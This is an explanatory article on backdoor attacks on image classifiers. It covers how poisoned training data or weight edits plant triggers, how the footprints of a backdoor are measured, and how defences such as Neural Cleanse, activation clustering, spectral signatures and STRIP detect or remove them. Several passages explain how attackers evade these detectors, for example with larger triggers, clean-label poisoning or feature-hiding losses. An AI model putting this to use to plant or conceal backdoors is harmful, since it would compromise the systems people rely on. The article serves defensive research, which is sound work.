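# Input-space and feature-space backdoor attacks on neural networks: how they differ in stealth and detectability

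## What a backdoor is and the three places it can show

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input carries a trigger, a pattern or transformation that the attacker chooses and keeps secret. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier with a backdoor sorts ordinary pictures about as well as a clean one does, but it assigns almost any picture with the trigger to the target class, which the attacker chooses. For example, a road-sign classifier might recognise ordinary stop signs but report a speed limit when a stop sign has a small yellow square stuck on it. Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor because the test pictures do not carry the trigger.

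An attacker wants the backdoor to go unnoticed, but it can show in more than one place. The trigger may look odd in the picture, or it may look ordinary to a person and still produce activity inside the network that no clean picture produces. In much of the research since the first attacks of 2017, attackers remove one of these signs and defenders then find another.

### Planting a backdoor through the training data

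The plainest method is to tamper with the data from which the network learns. BadNets, one of the earliest attacks, pastes a small patch onto some training images and changes their labels to the target class. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, give the altered image as

$$T(x) = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $p$ the patch, $m$ a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. The training set $\mathcal{D}_p$ now has two parts, the untouched pairs of image and label $\mathcal{D}_c$ and the poisoned pairs $\mathcal{D}_b$, each of the form $(T(x), t)$ with $t$ the target class. Training then proceeds as usual. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, write it as

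$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_p}\, \ell(f(x;\theta), y),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights and biases, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the prediction departs from the label. This is the ordinary training objective. The victim's own software does the attacker's work. If $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, the objective splits into

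$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_c}\,\ell(f(x;\theta),y) \;+\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_b}\,\ell(f(T(x);\theta),t).$$

The first term trains the network to classify clean pictures correctly, and the second trains it to produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. Since clean pictures rarely contain the trigger, the two terms seldom conflict, and a network of ordinary size can satisfy both.

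A clean-label attack alters training images but keeps their labels correct, so a person checking the data can't spot the attack by looking for wrong labels. The attacker can only use images that already belong to the target class, because the network has to learn to associate the trigger with that class. With ten classes of equal size, poisoning 5% of the training set means altering half of the target class.

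Two metrics describe how well a backdoor works, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines both as probabilities over test images. Benign accuracy (BA), which the paper calls clean accuracy, is $\Pr[f(x)=y]$, the accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is $\Pr[f(T(x))=t]$, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Evaluators usually exclude images that already belong to the target class, because otherwise a perfect clean model with ten classes would score an ASR of 10%.

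It is easy to get high ASR without changing BA. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) explains this for a simplified network, where training on poisoned data creates a detector for the trigger while accuracy on clean inputs stays at about 93%. The network's ability to learn its own features reduces the amount of poison needed. At one trigger strength, its ASR passed 50% with roughly a tenth of the share of poisoned training data that a linear model needed.

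### What each attacker leaves behind

A data-poisoning attacker can change some of the training data but does not control training. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, describe the typical case, in which the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face and a victim downloads it and trains on it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) note in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* that a defender in this situation has the whole training set, including the poisoned images, and full access to the training process. The defender can also inspect the finished model.

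A supply-chain attacker controls training or edits the weights, then hands over the finished model. The victim may have paid someone else to train it for lack of computing power, or may have downloaded it. The defender has the model and usually a small set of clean images, but not the poisoned data, which may never have existed if the attacker edited the weights directly. An attacker who controls training can also add terms to the loss solely to conceal the backdoor. In a rarer variant that Yu and colleagues consider, the attacker flips bits in the memory of a machine already running the model, so the defender could not have found the backdoor by inspecting the downloaded file.

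The last source of evidence is the inputs a model receives once it is in use, which a defender can examine as they arrive. Both attackers leave evidence there. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that this method cannot expose a backdoored model until a triggered input arrives, which is when the attack itself happens.

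Attacks are hard to compare fairly because attackers and defenders have different levels of access. A defense that filters training images can't help someone who received only the model. An attacker who controls the entire training process has more ways to hide a backdoor than one who can only add images to the dataset, so better stealth doesn't by itself show that the first attack is better.

### One backdoor in three spaces

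In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence of a backdoor into three spaces, which they call "three views of the same backdoor". Input space is the data the model receives, here pixels. Feature space is the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes from an input on the way to an answer. Researchers usually take these from the layer just before the last. Parameter space is the model's weights and biases. A footprint is a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour in one of these spaces.

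Suppose a classifier labels 32-by-32-pixel pictures of signs as "stop" or "speed limit". The trigger is a yellow square three pixels wide, and the target class is "speed limit". In input space, the square covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, but it changes those nine a great deal. The trigger therefore barely affects a measure that averages change over the whole picture, but it shows up clearly in one that takes the largest change in any pixel.

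In this example, the network summarises each picture in three features. The first responds to red octagons, the second to round signs with numerals, and the third, because of the poisoned training, to yellow squares. A clean stop sign gives the features $(4, 1, 0)$, and the same sign with the yellow square gives $(4, 1, 5)$, so the trigger shifts the features by $\delta = (0, 0, 5)$. If it does this to every picture, the triggered pictures form a separate cluster in feature space, well away from the clean ones.

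The last layer turns the features $\phi(x)$ into a score for each class, $z_i = w_i^\top \phi(x) + b_i$, where $w_i$ are the weights of class $i$ and $b_i$ is its bias. Let the weights be $(1,0,0)$ for "stop" and $(0,1,1)$ for "speed limit", with biases of zero. The clean stop sign scores 4 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", so the network classifies it as "stop". With the square on it, the scores are 4 and 6, and the network classifies it as "speed limit". In parameter space, the backdoor shows in the third weight of "speed limit", which connects the square detector to the target class, and in the earlier layers' weights that form the detector.

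Yu and colleagues put the same arithmetic in general form. For the backdoor to work, the target class $t$ must beat every other class $j$:

$$(w_t - w_j)^\top \phi(x) \;+\; (w_t - w_j)^\top \delta \;+\; (b_t - b_j) \;>\; 0.$$

They require a positive margin where the formula above has zero. In the toy case the terms are $-3$, $5$ and $0$. The first term measures how strongly the clean picture indicates its true class, and the shift and the bias together must offset it.

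Suppose the attacker now wants triggered pictures to mix with clean ones in feature space, and shrinks the shift from 5 to 1. The third weight must then exceed 3 for the backdoor to work. Raising the bias of "speed limit" by 2 lowers that threshold to 1, but it also cuts the margin by which clean stop signs win from 3 to 1. The smaller shift is harder to detect in feature space, but it requires larger changes to the weights or bias. Yu and colleagues describe something close to this in real networks. When the shift is large, training aligns the target class's weights with it and enlarges them. When the shift is small, training adjusts the weights along it or raises the bias. The details vary with the architecture.

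A single shift describes a trigger's effect in a real network fairly well. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) reports that in backdoored models, a trigger often displaces many different inputs in the same direction in at least one layer. It suggests that simple patterns produce this shared shift early in the network, while more structured triggers do so only in deeper layers. Abad and colleagues averaged the displacement over many images and found that the last layer responded to that average direction strongly for the target class and weakly for the others. They also found that quite different patterns could push an image in the same direction. Even after defences had reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance, these alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A backdoor can therefore respond to several triggers, and finding or disabling one of them need not remove the backdoor.

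Looking only near the last layer is a common simplification. *FLARE* (2024) compared poisoned and clean samples layer by layer. For a version of BadNets that sends different classes to different targets, the two groups separated in the shallow and middle layers, then merged again in later layers.

### Three meanings of "feature-space attack"

The phrase "feature-space attack" has at least three meanings in current use and does not follow from these definitions. One paper may classify an attack as feature-space while another classifies the same attack as input-space.

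Cheng and colleagues formally define a feature-space attack as one where the difference between $T(x)$ and $x$ "is not a constant". The attacker's secret is then a procedure, such as one that gives any photograph the look of a sunset, and it changes different pixels in different pictures. Yu and colleagues still divide attacks in roughly this way in 2026. Despite its name, the definition concerns only pixels, not internal activations. Taken literally, it is also far too broad. Subtracting $x$ from the BadNets formula leaves $m \odot (p - x)$, which depends on the picture underneath the patch, so even a simple fixed patch would qualify. Cheng and colleagues accept this and count existing pixel-space attacks as instances of their definition. Their own attack differs because the pattern itself varies from one picture to the next. "Input-dependent trigger" is a better name for this kind of pattern,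 which includes warps and image styles but not fixed patches.

Xu and colleagues mostly use "feature-space attack" differently, for an attack designed so that triggered and clean inputs have similar internal activations. The attacker may penalise the distance between these activations during training. An attacker who doesn't control training may instead add images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which makes the trigger a less reliable sign of the target class. These are feature-hiding attacks. However, Xu and colleagues don't use the term consistently. They list WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warp of the image, among the input-space attacks in their literature review and among the "feature space attacks" when they discuss their results. WaNet belongs in the first category, not among the feature-hiding attacks, because its trigger is input-dependent and its inventors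 designed it to be hard for people to notice.

The loosest usage covers any attack that works directly on the network's internals, whether its representations or its weights. Abbasi and colleagues, for example, classify attacks by "representation stage", and under that heading they group attacks that draw many inputs towards the target class's region of feature space with attacks that rewrite weights. Attacks that rewrite weights deserve a separate name because they can work without any poisoned data. Xu and colleagues call them parameter-space attacks, but "weight-edit attack" makes it clearer that the attacker plants the backdoor by changing parameters directly.

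These labels can overlap. For example, an attacker can combine an input-dependent trigger with a training loss that hides the trigger's effect on the activations. Xu and colleagues stress that every backdoor ends up in the parameters, whatever route it took. Input-space and feature-space backdoors therefore differ in where the attack enters (the images, the training procedure or the weights) and in the space where the attacker has tried to hide it.

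### What defenders do, and how researchers measure a footprint

Defences likewise differ in what they examine. Dataset filtering searches the training set for poisoned examples and removes them. Input screening tests each input on arrival for signs of a trigger. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a trigger that a suspect model would respond to. The early method Neural Cleanse searches among pixels, while its successor FeatureRE searches with constraints on the activations. Pruning switches off the neurons or channels that appear to carry the backdoor. Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on clean data, so that it unlearns the response to the trigger. Pruning and fine-tuning can repair a model without first confirming that it has a backdoor.

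A backdoor that evades one defence may be easy for another to detect. Tajalli and colleagues therefore measure a backdoor's stealth by the traces it leaves rather than by whether it evades defences. Two of their measures are very common in this field.

The silhouette score puts a number on latent separability, the degree to which triggered and clean inputs form distinct groups in feature space. For one sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the other group. Its score is

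$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the average over all samples lies between $-1$ and $1$. If triggered samples lie about 1 apart from each other and 5 from the clean ones, each scores 0.8. If the distances are 1 and 1.1 the score drops to about 0.09, and the groups are nearly indistinguishable.

Researchers use the score in two situations. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) applies it to samples already known to be poisoned or clean, to show how well an attack has blended the poisoned ones in. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) applies it for a defender, who doesn't know which samples are poisoned. The method splits the activations of each class into two clusters and uses the score to measure how well the split fits. A low score suggests that the class is one natural group and therefore clean,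 while a high score suggests two groups, and the method treats the smaller one as suspect. This assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 5% on ten equal classes, an attack that changes labels supplies about a third of the images labelled with the target class, which is well below half, but a clean-label attack supplies exactly half, so the assumption fails.

The scores also depend on how the features are represented. Tajalli and colleagues compute them on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, a visualisation technique that is partly random and does not preserve distances. These scores are useful for ranking attacks that went through the same procedure, but they mean little on their own.

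Trigger-activated change (TAC) looks at individual channels. A channel is one of the parallel filters in a layer of an image network; the final layers of ResNet18, a standard mid-sized network, have 512 of them. TAC records how much a channel's activation moves when the true trigger is added to an input. Zheng and colleagues introduced it, and Xu and colleagues define it for channel $k$ of layer $l$ as

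$$\mathrm{TAC}_l^{(k)}(\mathcal{D}_c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_c|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_c} \left\| f_l^{(k)}(x) - f_l^{(k)}(T(x)) \right\|_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ is here a small set of clean images and $f_l^{(k)}(x)$ the channel's output for image $x$. In the toy network the three features have TAC values of 0, 0 and 5, which singles out the square detector at once. After the attacker shrinks the shift, the values are 0, 0 and 1. The enlarged weight in the last layer does not show up at all, because TAC measures activations, even though Tajalli and colleagues file it under parameter space on the ground that it identifies the components responsible.

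TAC is a tool for researchers, because computing it requires the trigger, which Zheng and colleagues note a defender generally does not have. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) presents a defence that tries to overcome this by reconstructing the changes. A conspicuous trigger will change the activations of some channels even in a clean network, so Tajalli and colleagues also report a backdoored model's TAC divided by that of a clean one. When they retrained four attacks with different random seeds, TAC typically varied by about 17%.

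### Two studies with comparable numbers

Researchers usually test a new attack with their own choice of network, data and rival methods, so results from separate papers are seldom comparable. Two studies test many attacks under the same conditions.

Xu and colleagues tested 12 published attacks and 17 defences. They mainly used ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training in ten classes, and poisoned 5% of them (2,500 images). They repeated part of the work on traffic signs and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The defences were four pruning methods, five fine-tuning methods, five forms of trigger inversion, two input screens and one method that finds poisoned training images using a specially trained model. Most were given 1% of the training data as clean reference material. An attack counted as defeated if its ASR fell below 60%. Only the nine pruning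 and fine-tuning methods were tested against every attack. In the main results, trigger inversion was tested against only one, Grond, which spreads the backdoor across the whole network. Xu and colleagues designed Grond and present it in the same paper as an improvement on the other 12, so they had a stake in the outcome.

In a paper from October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues measured the footprints of ten attacks. Five of the attacks need only poisoned data, four need control of training, and one needs direct access to the weights. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture in 100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, and the architectures are ResNet18, VGG16 and ViT-Small, a transformer. The main comparison uses ResNet18, the only architecture tested with all ten attacks. Nine attacks on four datasets at two poisoning rates, nominally 5% and 0.3%, plus the weight-edit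 attack once per dataset, make 76 configurations. Some rates had to be adjusted. On CIFAR-100, for example, no clean-label attack can poison 5% of the training set, because the target class makes up only 1% of it.

The study computed up to 16 measures for each configuration. Ten compare the image with and without the trigger, three describe feature space (including the silhouette score), and three describe the parameters. The last group includes TAC and the channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC), an upper bound on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input. UCLC is computed from the weights alone and is the only one of the 16 available to someone who has only the model. To combine measures with different units, the study converts each into a percentile within its dataset, where 0 is the smallest footprint. It also repeats the rankings without the configurations whose ASR fell below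 60% or 80%, because a backdoor that the model failed to learn leaves little to find and can be mistaken for a stealthy one.

Most configurations in the 2026 study were trained only once, with a single target class, although six of the ten attacks were retrained in selected settings as a check. The study is also not fully independent of the earlier one, because all ten of its attacks, including Grond, appear somewhere in the earlier study, and Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek co-wrote both.

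## BadNets: a fixed patch added to the training images

Much of the early work on backdoor attacks and defenses concerns a fixed patch. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a supply-chain attacker and a customer who checks the finished network only by its accuracy on test data. In practice they mostly just poisoned the training set, so later studies treat BadNets as an attack that requires only poisoned training data.

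### The digit and traffic-sign experiments

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean pictures. Gu and colleagues tested the single pixel on all 90 pairings of a digit with a wrong label. In any pairing, at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the attacker's label, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger was meant to make the network answer with the next digit up, so the network still had to recognise the digit. It gave a different answer on only 0.56% of triggered digits, and its error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

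The traffic-sign experiments used a system that finds signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With these triggers added, the backdoored systems classified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time, respectively. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% with the three backdoors, in the same order.

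The loss behind those averages was uneven across classes. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the network trained with the square trigger and to 76.3% in the one trained with the bomb. A customer who tested each class separately and knew what accuracy to expect might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical trigger can work in a photograph, but one photograph is too few to estimate how often it does.

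The last experiment concerned transfer learning, in which a user retrains part of a trained network for a related task. The user retrained the final layers of the American sign classifier on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network built from a clean classifier scored 72.7% and 70.2%. So the backdoor survived in a weakened form. To strengthen it, the researchers found the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them. A factor of 20 reduced accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs, but also to 68.3% on clean signs.

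### Why a constant patch is easy to learn and easy to look for

A filter in the first layer of an image network computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. If the patch is $p$ and the filter's weights are $w$, the response is $w^\top p$, which for a fixed norm of $w$ is largest when $w$ has the same pattern as $p$. A single filter can therefore detect the patch. Training readily produces such a filter because every poisoned image contains the same patch and has the same label, so the weight updates that favour the patch accumulate. The rest of the image varies and usually indicates some other class, so the updates that favour it largely cancel.

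Gu and colleagues found such filters when they plotted the first layer of their digit networks. The traffic-sign networks had none, probably because the signs and the patches on them appear at many sizes and angles. Instead, they had three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present.

Networks also learn the patch quickly. Xu and colleagues describe a defence that relies on this. The loss falls much sooner on poisoned images than on clean ones, so a defender who monitors the early part of training can pick out the images whose loss drops unusually early. The attack needs few poisoned images. When Tajalli and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or 150 images, still gave an ASR of 100%.

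The patch is easy to learn because it is fixed, but this also gives a defender something constant to look for. If one patch works on every image, a search can recover it. If it shifts every image's features in the same way, those features will separate the poisoned training images from the clean ones. If it works regardless of the rest of the image, a defender can alter the rest and check whether the model's prediction changes. Four well-known defences are based on these ideas.

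### Neural Cleanse: the smallest patch for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compares classes by the size of the smallest patch that makes the network assign every picture to a given class $t$. In a clean network, this patch must cover a lot of the image because it has to overcome whatever each picture shows. If $t$ is the target of a backdoor, the attacker's patch already has this effect, so the smallest patch that works can be no larger than the attacker's.

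The defender looks for this smallest patch by optimisation. With $X$ a set of clean images, $m$ a mask and $p$ a pattern, the problem for class $t$ is

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\,\ell\big(f(x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m),\,t\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

The expression inside $f$ is the BadNets formula, except that the mask may take any value from 0 to 1, so gradient descent can adjust it in small steps. The first term falls as the network's predictions for the patched images move toward class $t$. The second is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels that the patch replaces, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that adding the patch still makes the network classify more than 99% of the clean images as $t$. They run the search once for every class and record the size of each mask.

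It remains to decide when a mask is suspiciously small. An average and a standard deviation would serve badly here, because one extreme value distorts both. The method uses medians instead. It takes the distance of each mask size from the median size, finds the median of those distances (the median absolute deviation, or MAD), and multiplies it by 1.4826, a constant that makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The anomaly index of class $i$ is

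$$A_i = \frac{\big|\,\|m_i\|_1 - \mathrm{median}\,\big|}{1.4826\cdot \mathrm{MAD}},$$

and the method flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

In an invented example, a network with ten classes has mask sizes of 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5. The sorted distances from it are 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5, 12.5, 17.5, 17.5, 22.5 and 77.5, and their median is 12.5. Multiplying that by 1.4826 gives about 18.5. The class at 20 scores $77.5/18.5$, or about 4.2, so the method flags it. The class at 80 scores 0.9 and is not flagged.

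With the same figures, the test would miss the attacker's patch if it had needed a mask of 65, because that class would have scored only 1.75. The test would miss any mask above about 60. It also fails when too many classes have backdoors. With five classes at 20 and the other five at 100 to 120, the median drops to 60 and the scaled MAD rises to 59, so the backdoored classes score only 0.7 and the test flags none of them.

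Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks. They built four with the BadNets procedure, for digits, traffic signs and two face datasets, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two came from an attack in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean networks were all below 2. The method flagged the true target class every time. It also wrongly flagged 23 other classes in a face network with 1,283 classes, and one in another face network.

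The patches recovered from the BadNets models appeared where the attacker had placed the originals, but they were often smaller. The recovered mask was 12 pixels instead of 16 for the digit model, and 171 instead of 576 for one face network. A network evidently does not need to learn the whole trigger, and the penalty on size removes pixels that don't contribute to the attack. Each recovered patch had an ASR above 97.5%.

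The defender needs full access to the network, a set of correctly labelled clean images and a fair amount of computing time, but not the poisoned training data, so someone who has only downloaded a model can use the method. Running time grows with the number of classes. The face network, with 1,283 classes, took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Stopping each search early and completing only the most promising ones cut this to 1.3 hours.

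The defense depends on the trigger being a static patch much smaller than the one a class without a backdoor would require. In the traffic-sign network, which has 43 classes, Wang and colleagues could hide the target class by enlarging the square beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the larger face network. They could also defeat the outlier test in the traffic-sign network by giving more than eight classes their own triggers, although the search still recovered each trigger correctly. A patch that covers a fifth of a picture is hard to overlook, so the size limit does little to weaken the defense against BadNets. It matters far more when the attacker replaces the patch with a warp or style change that alters nearly every pixel.

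### Activation clustering: two groups under one label

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned images. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* is based on the observation that a network gives a clean speed-limit sign and a poisoned stop sign the same label for different reasons. The network recognises the clean sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but in the poisoned sign it detects the features of a stop sign together with the trigger. The activations in the last hidden layer should therefore differ between the two.

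The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, and sorts the images by label. Distances mean little when each image has thousands of coordinates, so the defender compresses the activations to a few dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in data. Finally, $k$-means clustering with $k=2$ divides each class into two groups by assigning each image to the nearer of two centres.

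Because $k$-means always returns two groups, whether or not the class contains poison, the defender needs a way to tell whether either group is poisoned. The paper suggests three. The first is the silhouette score, with a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The second is to compare the groups' sizes, since a clean class tends to split into roughly equal halves, while a class with 15% poison splits into about 15% and 85%. The third takes longer but gives more information. The defender removes a suspect group, trains a new network without it, and has the new network classify the removed images. Let $l$ be the number classified as their given label and $q$ the number classified as the most common other label. The group counts as poisoned if $l/q$ is below 1. For example, suppose the new network, which has never learned the trigger, classifies 90 of 100 removed "speed-limit" images as stop signs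 and only 8 as speed-limit signs. The ratio is about 0.09, and the defender has also learned that the attacker took the images from the stop-sign class.

The tests covered BadNets triggers on digits and traffic signs, as well as a trigger in film reviews. The film-review trigger was a made-up signature at the end of a positive review that the attacker had relabelled as negative. The poisoned examples landed in a different group from the clean ones more than 99% of the time. A person can confirm that a suspect group is poisoned by looking at it. In the traffic-sign data, the group's small pictures were plainly stop signs with a note stuck on them.

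The method requires the poisoned training set and a network trained on it, but no data known to be clean, which was its main advantage over the defences of the time. The trigger must also move the features far enough for two groups to form, and even a fixed trigger may not do this. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where poisoned and clean images do not separate well. Adaptive poisoning attacks deliberately cause the same overlap.

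### Spectral signatures: one direction with too much variance

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses the same data without dividing each class in two. The method finds the direction in feature space along which the images of a class vary most, then removes the images that lie farthest out along it.

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images under one label are poisoned, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the average features of the clean images and those of the poisoned ones. If $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariances of the clean and poisoned groups, which describe how each spreads around its own average, the covariance of the mixture is

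$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The last term exists only because the two averages differ, and it adds variance only along $\Delta$. When it is large enough, the direction of greatest variance in the whole class lies close to $\Delta$. The defender can therefore find the direction of $\Delta$ without knowing which images are poisoned.

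In practice, let $R(x_i)$ be the features of image $i$ and $\hat R$ the average for its label. The method subtracts $\hat R$ from each feature vector, stacks the results into a matrix, and computes the top right singular vector $v$ of that matrix, which is the direction of greatest variance. Each image then receives the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned images per class, deletes 1.5 times that many of the highest-ranked images from every class, and retrains the network from scratch on the rest.

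Tran and colleagues prove that the approach separates the groups almost completely if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. Take a class of 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, with a variance of 1 in every direction and a gap of 8. The condition holds, since 64 exceeds 60. The gap adds $0.1\times0.9\times64$, or 5.8, to the variance along its own direction, which then stands out clearly. The overall average lies 0.8 from the centre of the clean group and 7.2 from that of the poisoned group, so a typical clean image scores about 0.6 and a typical poisoned one about 52. With only 10 poisoned images in the class, the theorem would demand a gap of about 24. An attacker who poisons less is harder to catch, provided the backdoor still works.

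The experiments used CIFAR-10. The attacker added a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L) to images of one class and relabelled them as another. With 250 poisoned images, the network assigned around 90% of triggered test images to the target class. After one round of filtering and retraining, it misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's, and the filter often removed every poisoned image.

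The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to pixels, where the natural variation between pictures is much larger than the effect of a small mark. It worked on later layers because training had amplified the mark there. With simpler statistics on those layers, such as the length of each feature vector, the clean and poisoned images still overlapped. This may also explain why the method works on single-pixel triggers when clustering fails. A shift too small to dominate the distances between images can still dominate the variance along one well-chosen direction.

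The filter needs the training data and a reasonable estimate of how much of it is poisoned. If the estimate is too low, some poisoned images remain, while too high an estimate discards good data because the method also deletes images from clean classes. The technique is still used outside vision. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where attacks reached an ASR of 100% with 1% of the training data poisoned.

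### STRIP: an answer that will not change

STRIP screens inputs by blending each incoming picture with a series of clean ones and comparing the network's predictions for the blends. Blending makes an ordinary stop sign hard to recognise, so the predictions become uncertain and inconsistent. A BadNets patch is still present in the blends, so the network keeps predicting the target class. According to Tajalli and colleagues' summary, consistently low entropy across the blends indicates a trigger.

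Entropy here measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. If the defender makes $N$ blends and the network gives class $i$ the probability $y_{n,i}$ on blend $n$, the average entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

If a two-class network assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the blends of a clean stop sign, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1. If it assigns 0.99 and 0.01 to the blends of a triggered sign, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The defender first measures the entropy of known clean pictures and sets a threshold that few of them fall below, then rejects any input whose entropy is below that threshold.

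STRIP needs only some clean pictures and the network's output probabilities, not the weights or the training data. A customer who can only send queries to someone else's network could run it, but would need many predictions for every one they wanted. The test depends on the trigger surviving the blend and overriding everything else in it, which a patch in a corner usually does. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that STRIP fails when the trigger sits near the centre of the picture or overlaps the main object, which an attacker can arrange even with a fixed patch.

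Neural Cleanse offers another way to screen inputs. Once it has recovered a patch, the defender identifies the neurons the patch activates and rejects inputs that activate them strongly. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, this screen missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered inputs in the four BadNets models.

### How large a footprint the patch leaves

Tajalli and colleagues' measurements also suggest that BadNets is conspicuous inside the network. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, BadNets has a silhouette score of 0.507, the second highest of the nine attacks that poison training data. At a rate of 0.3%, the score falls to 0.355, but the backdoor works just as well.

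BadNets has a TAC of only 3.90 at the 5% rate, the fourth lowest of the ten attacks. But a small patch barely changes a clean network's activations, so the ratio of the backdoored model's TAC to a clean model's is a fairer measure. The study multiplies this ratio by the Lipschitz bound for each channel, to find channels that both respond to the trigger and strongly influence later layers. BadNets averages 16.2 on this combined measure, the second highest of the ten. This measure is also steadier than TAC, varying by about 7% between training runs.

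### Removing the backdoor

The backdoor leaves clear traces, and fine-pruning is the obvious way to try to remove it. The defender feeds clean images through the network and prunes the neurons that stay dormant, on the theory that they are reserved for the trigger. Pruning stops when accuracy on clean data has dropped by a set amount, and the defender then trains the network further on clean data to repair the damage. Xu and colleagues tested fine-pruning and eight other methods on a BadNets model trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned.

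| Method | What it does | BA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 93.1 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons dormant on clean images, then fine-tunes | 92.4 | 71.7 |
| ANP | Removes neurons that activate the backdoor when noise disturbs their weights | 91.6 | 1.1 |
| CLP | Removes channels with a high Lipschitz bound, using no data | 89.0 | 49.0 |
| RNP | Makes the network unlearn and relearn clean data, then removes the neurons this exposes | 84.0 | 13.8 |
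| Plain fine-tuning | Trains further on clean images | 91.1 | 44.0 |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes so as to shrink unusually large weights | 92.0 | 2.8 |
| I-BAU | Searches for changes that mislead the network and trains against them | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| FST | Fine-tunes while pushing the features away from their old values | 92.4 | 13.1 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | Reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it | 91.3 | 13.1 |

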